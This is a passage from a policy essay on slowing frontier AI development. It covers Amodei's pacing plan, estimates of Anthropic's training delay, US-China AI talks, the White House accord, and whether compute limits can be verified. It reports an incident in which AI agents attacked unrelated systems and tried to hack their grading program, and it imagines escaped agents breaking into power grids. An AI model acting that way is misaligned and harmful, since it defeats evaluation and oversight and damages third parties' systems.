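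The Cold War example is also awkward, because the crises Kreps lists all came after the United States had built the atomic bomb, and most came after the Soviet Union had one. Uncertainty can evidently last for years after a new weapon arrives.

Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could shorten a long, dangerous wait. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, the wait is already short, and each month cut from it removes a larger share of the time available for safety work.

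In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is already making AI less safe. AI companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

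### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei runs a frontier AI company and fears a Chinese lead, so his call for a slowdown drew attention. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

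The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. The plan has three steps:

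- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

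Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei said the company had begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed legislation including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

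In the sequel, Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better AI.

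### Six weeks or three days?

The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small because the delay leaves most of the causes of AI progress untouched.

Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of a laboratory's research compute, so most of the work that leads to a better model can go on. When the run starts, it can use better methods and more chips. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows 2.6-fold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year. Six weeks of progress would then shorten a 13-week training run to about 10 weeks, so the model would be finished only about three weeks late.

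Slowing one company by six weeks can delay a dangerous capability by only a few days worldwide, because its competitors keep working. As a hypothetical example, if a competitor would have reached the capability ten days after Anthropic, holding Anthropic back for six weeks would postpone the danger by ten days. If the competitor would have got there first, holding Anthropic back would not postpone the danger at all.

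A delay can still be useful if Anthropic spends the six weeks improving its security, since that makes its next model harder to steal. Amodei also hopes to set an example. He argues that competitors copy good safety practices because they want to hire people who care about safety. This may work for cheap practices, but a competitor that copies a delay gives up sales. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in legal limits on the pace of AI development, which would make it harder for others to overtake it.

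Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei also seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees because he thinks reducing the risks that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

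### How long can the leader wait?

Amodei says democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, which CAISI put at about six months. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept their current pace, China would catch up in six months. If American companies worked at half speed, China would catch up in a year, during which the Americans would make six months of progress. In both cases, the United States could delay its own AI by only six months before losing its lead.

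That is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. It helps explain why he wants to keep export controls while slowing down, because the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would allow a longer slowdown.

The calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese laboratories make half of their progress by copying American advances, an American pause would halve their speed, and they would need a year to close the same gap. The time the United States could pause before China caught up equals the American lead divided by the share of Chinese progress that doesn't depend on American advances. If the House committees are right that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, slowing down would be less risky for the United States than many of China's critics fear.

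In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) makes the usual objection that slowing down would help China, and agrees with President Trump that whoever wins in AI, wins. This objection is strongest if a small lead can become decisive. If it can't, the United States could fall behind and still catch up by copying, as Chinese companies do now.

Lifland would go further than Amodei and, as soon as possible, pause research that makes AI more capable. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. The United States would resume the research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

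A pause would be a convincing signal because it requires a sacrifice. In a game of trust, that could be enough to make both states hold back. But if the United States paused while it negotiated, its lead would shrink. If China prolonged the talks for six months, it could catch up without agreeing to anything.

### What would a Chinese lead mean?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Amodei wrote that it would put China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Better AI does not supply the minerals, factories and trained soldiers that a drone force needs.

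The war in Ukraine supports Bauschard on this point, because the drones used there don't need frontier models. Cyberattacks support Amodei's view better, because a state with a much stronger model could use it within days.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that China could dominate democracies if it kept control. The better criticism is that American companies run the same risk, so an American lead offers little protection if nobody can control advanced AI.

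Bauschard also warns that a large American lead might frighten China into acting. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. This risk makes a lead a poor substitute for an agreement, because export controls that give American companies time to be careful could also convince China that it must act soon.

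### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the United States left chip export controls out of the proposal.

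During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American account in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) closely matches the Chinese one in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American version calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is Trump's name for AI in general. Neither government announced any limit on how powerful AI may become.

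*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. It notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control.

On 10 November, Bessent said the U.S.-China AI dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November round had not yet taken place. Public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

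Even a simple communication channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese power companies, Chinese officials might take this for sabotage and retaliate, unless the Americans quickly warned them and helped stop the agents. But a state that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident, so the channel would work better if each country could independently check what the other told it.

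### What the White House accord asks of companies

Four days after Xi's visit ended, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that companies are to monitor their own systems and that Congress could later turn the commitments into law.

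Reuters reported in December 2026 that the government had given the companies until the end of that month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the same report.

Nothing in the accord requires a company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might still make a later slowdown easier. If companies get used to outside auditors, a government that wanted to limit training would already have people who could check compliance. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it covers only American companies, so it gives China no promise and the United States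 no information about Chinese laboratories.

### A warning from Beijing

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

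The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never take loss of control seriously, since the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials. It does not show that they would accept limits on Chinese AI. A country that is behind has a reason to favour a general slowdown, and China gave up nothing by publishing the warning. It would be stronger evidence if the government held back a Chinese model or let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory.

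### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement to slow down needs limits that each side can check. It could limit the number of advanced chips a country has, the size of its training runs or what its data centres do. Outsiders can already see some of this.

| To check | What outsiders can see now | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The output and sales of the few factories that make advanced ones | Smuggled chips, and what buyers do with the rest |
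| Data centres | The buildings, and signs of how much power they use | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Training runs | Published test results and the abilities of released models | Secret models and small experiments |

Kreps is fairly optimistic that tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could verify a lot without intrusive inspections. The argument is most convincing for very large projects. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 450 megawatts, which is very hard to hide.

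Better methods would gradually undermine the limit. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, after three years 12,000 chips and 17 megawatts would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time. A state could hide that many chips in an ordinary data centre. The treaty's members could lower the limit every year, but it would then restrict more and more harmless work. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Checks on chips could therefore allow more time for safety research, but they wouldn't be enough on their own to enforce a permanent ban.

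Faster research also makes cheating easier. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would have a 93% chance of catching a project that takes a year, but only a 49% chance of catching one that takes three months. An inspection system that would be good enough today might fail once AI does most of the research.

Inspectors inside the laboratories would see far more than outside observers. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to the bank's own government. It is hard to imagine China letting American evaluators work inside DeepSeek with the same access as employees, or the United States letting Chinese evaluators do so at Anthropic. An evaluator with enough access to confirm that a laboratory is keeping to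 a limit could probably also learn how its best model works.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, according to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons need specialised facilities that inspectors can visit without seeing much else. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so an inspector would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The cartel might help with drones, but it wouldn't stop a civilian company from building superintelligence.

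Joint safety research needs much less checking than limits on AI do. Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed even if every attempt to limit AI fails, because it would make whoever reaches superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. The two countries would have to share safety methods without sharing ways to make AI more capable, but the same research sometimes improves both safety and capability.

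### Could deployment continue?

A limit on developing frontier models would not have to stop a country from using AI. Hospitals, factories and armies could keep running finished models and getting better at using them. Amodei's plan similarly aims to slow improvements in capability without halting training. Such an agreement would suit a country that cares more about adopting AI than advancing the frontier, as China's government appears to.

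But wide deployment would leave each country with enough hardware to break the agreement quickly. In the earlier example, 320,000 chips could complete the banned training run in 90 days. A country with ten times as many chips serving customers could in theory complete it in nine days, before its rival had time to respond. In practice it would take longer, because scattered deployment sites lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. A treaty could therefore limit the number of chips in any one tightly connected cluster without limiting the number of scattered deployment sites. Inspectors would then have to check the cables as well as count the chips, and better methods of training across distant sites would weaken the limit.

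A limit on clusters would also miss much of the research. Thousands of copies of a finished model can design better AI in the same data centres that serve customers, and the two uses look alike from outside. An agreement to prevent recursive self-improvement would have to cover what the copies were doing, and only someone with access to a laboratory's records could check that.

The two countries would also disagree about where to set the limit. If both stopped where they are now, the United States would keep its lead of months and China would have to agree to stay behind. If China were allowed to catch up first, the United States would give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect. Amodei also wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips, but Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept limits on their AI from a country that is already restricting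 it.
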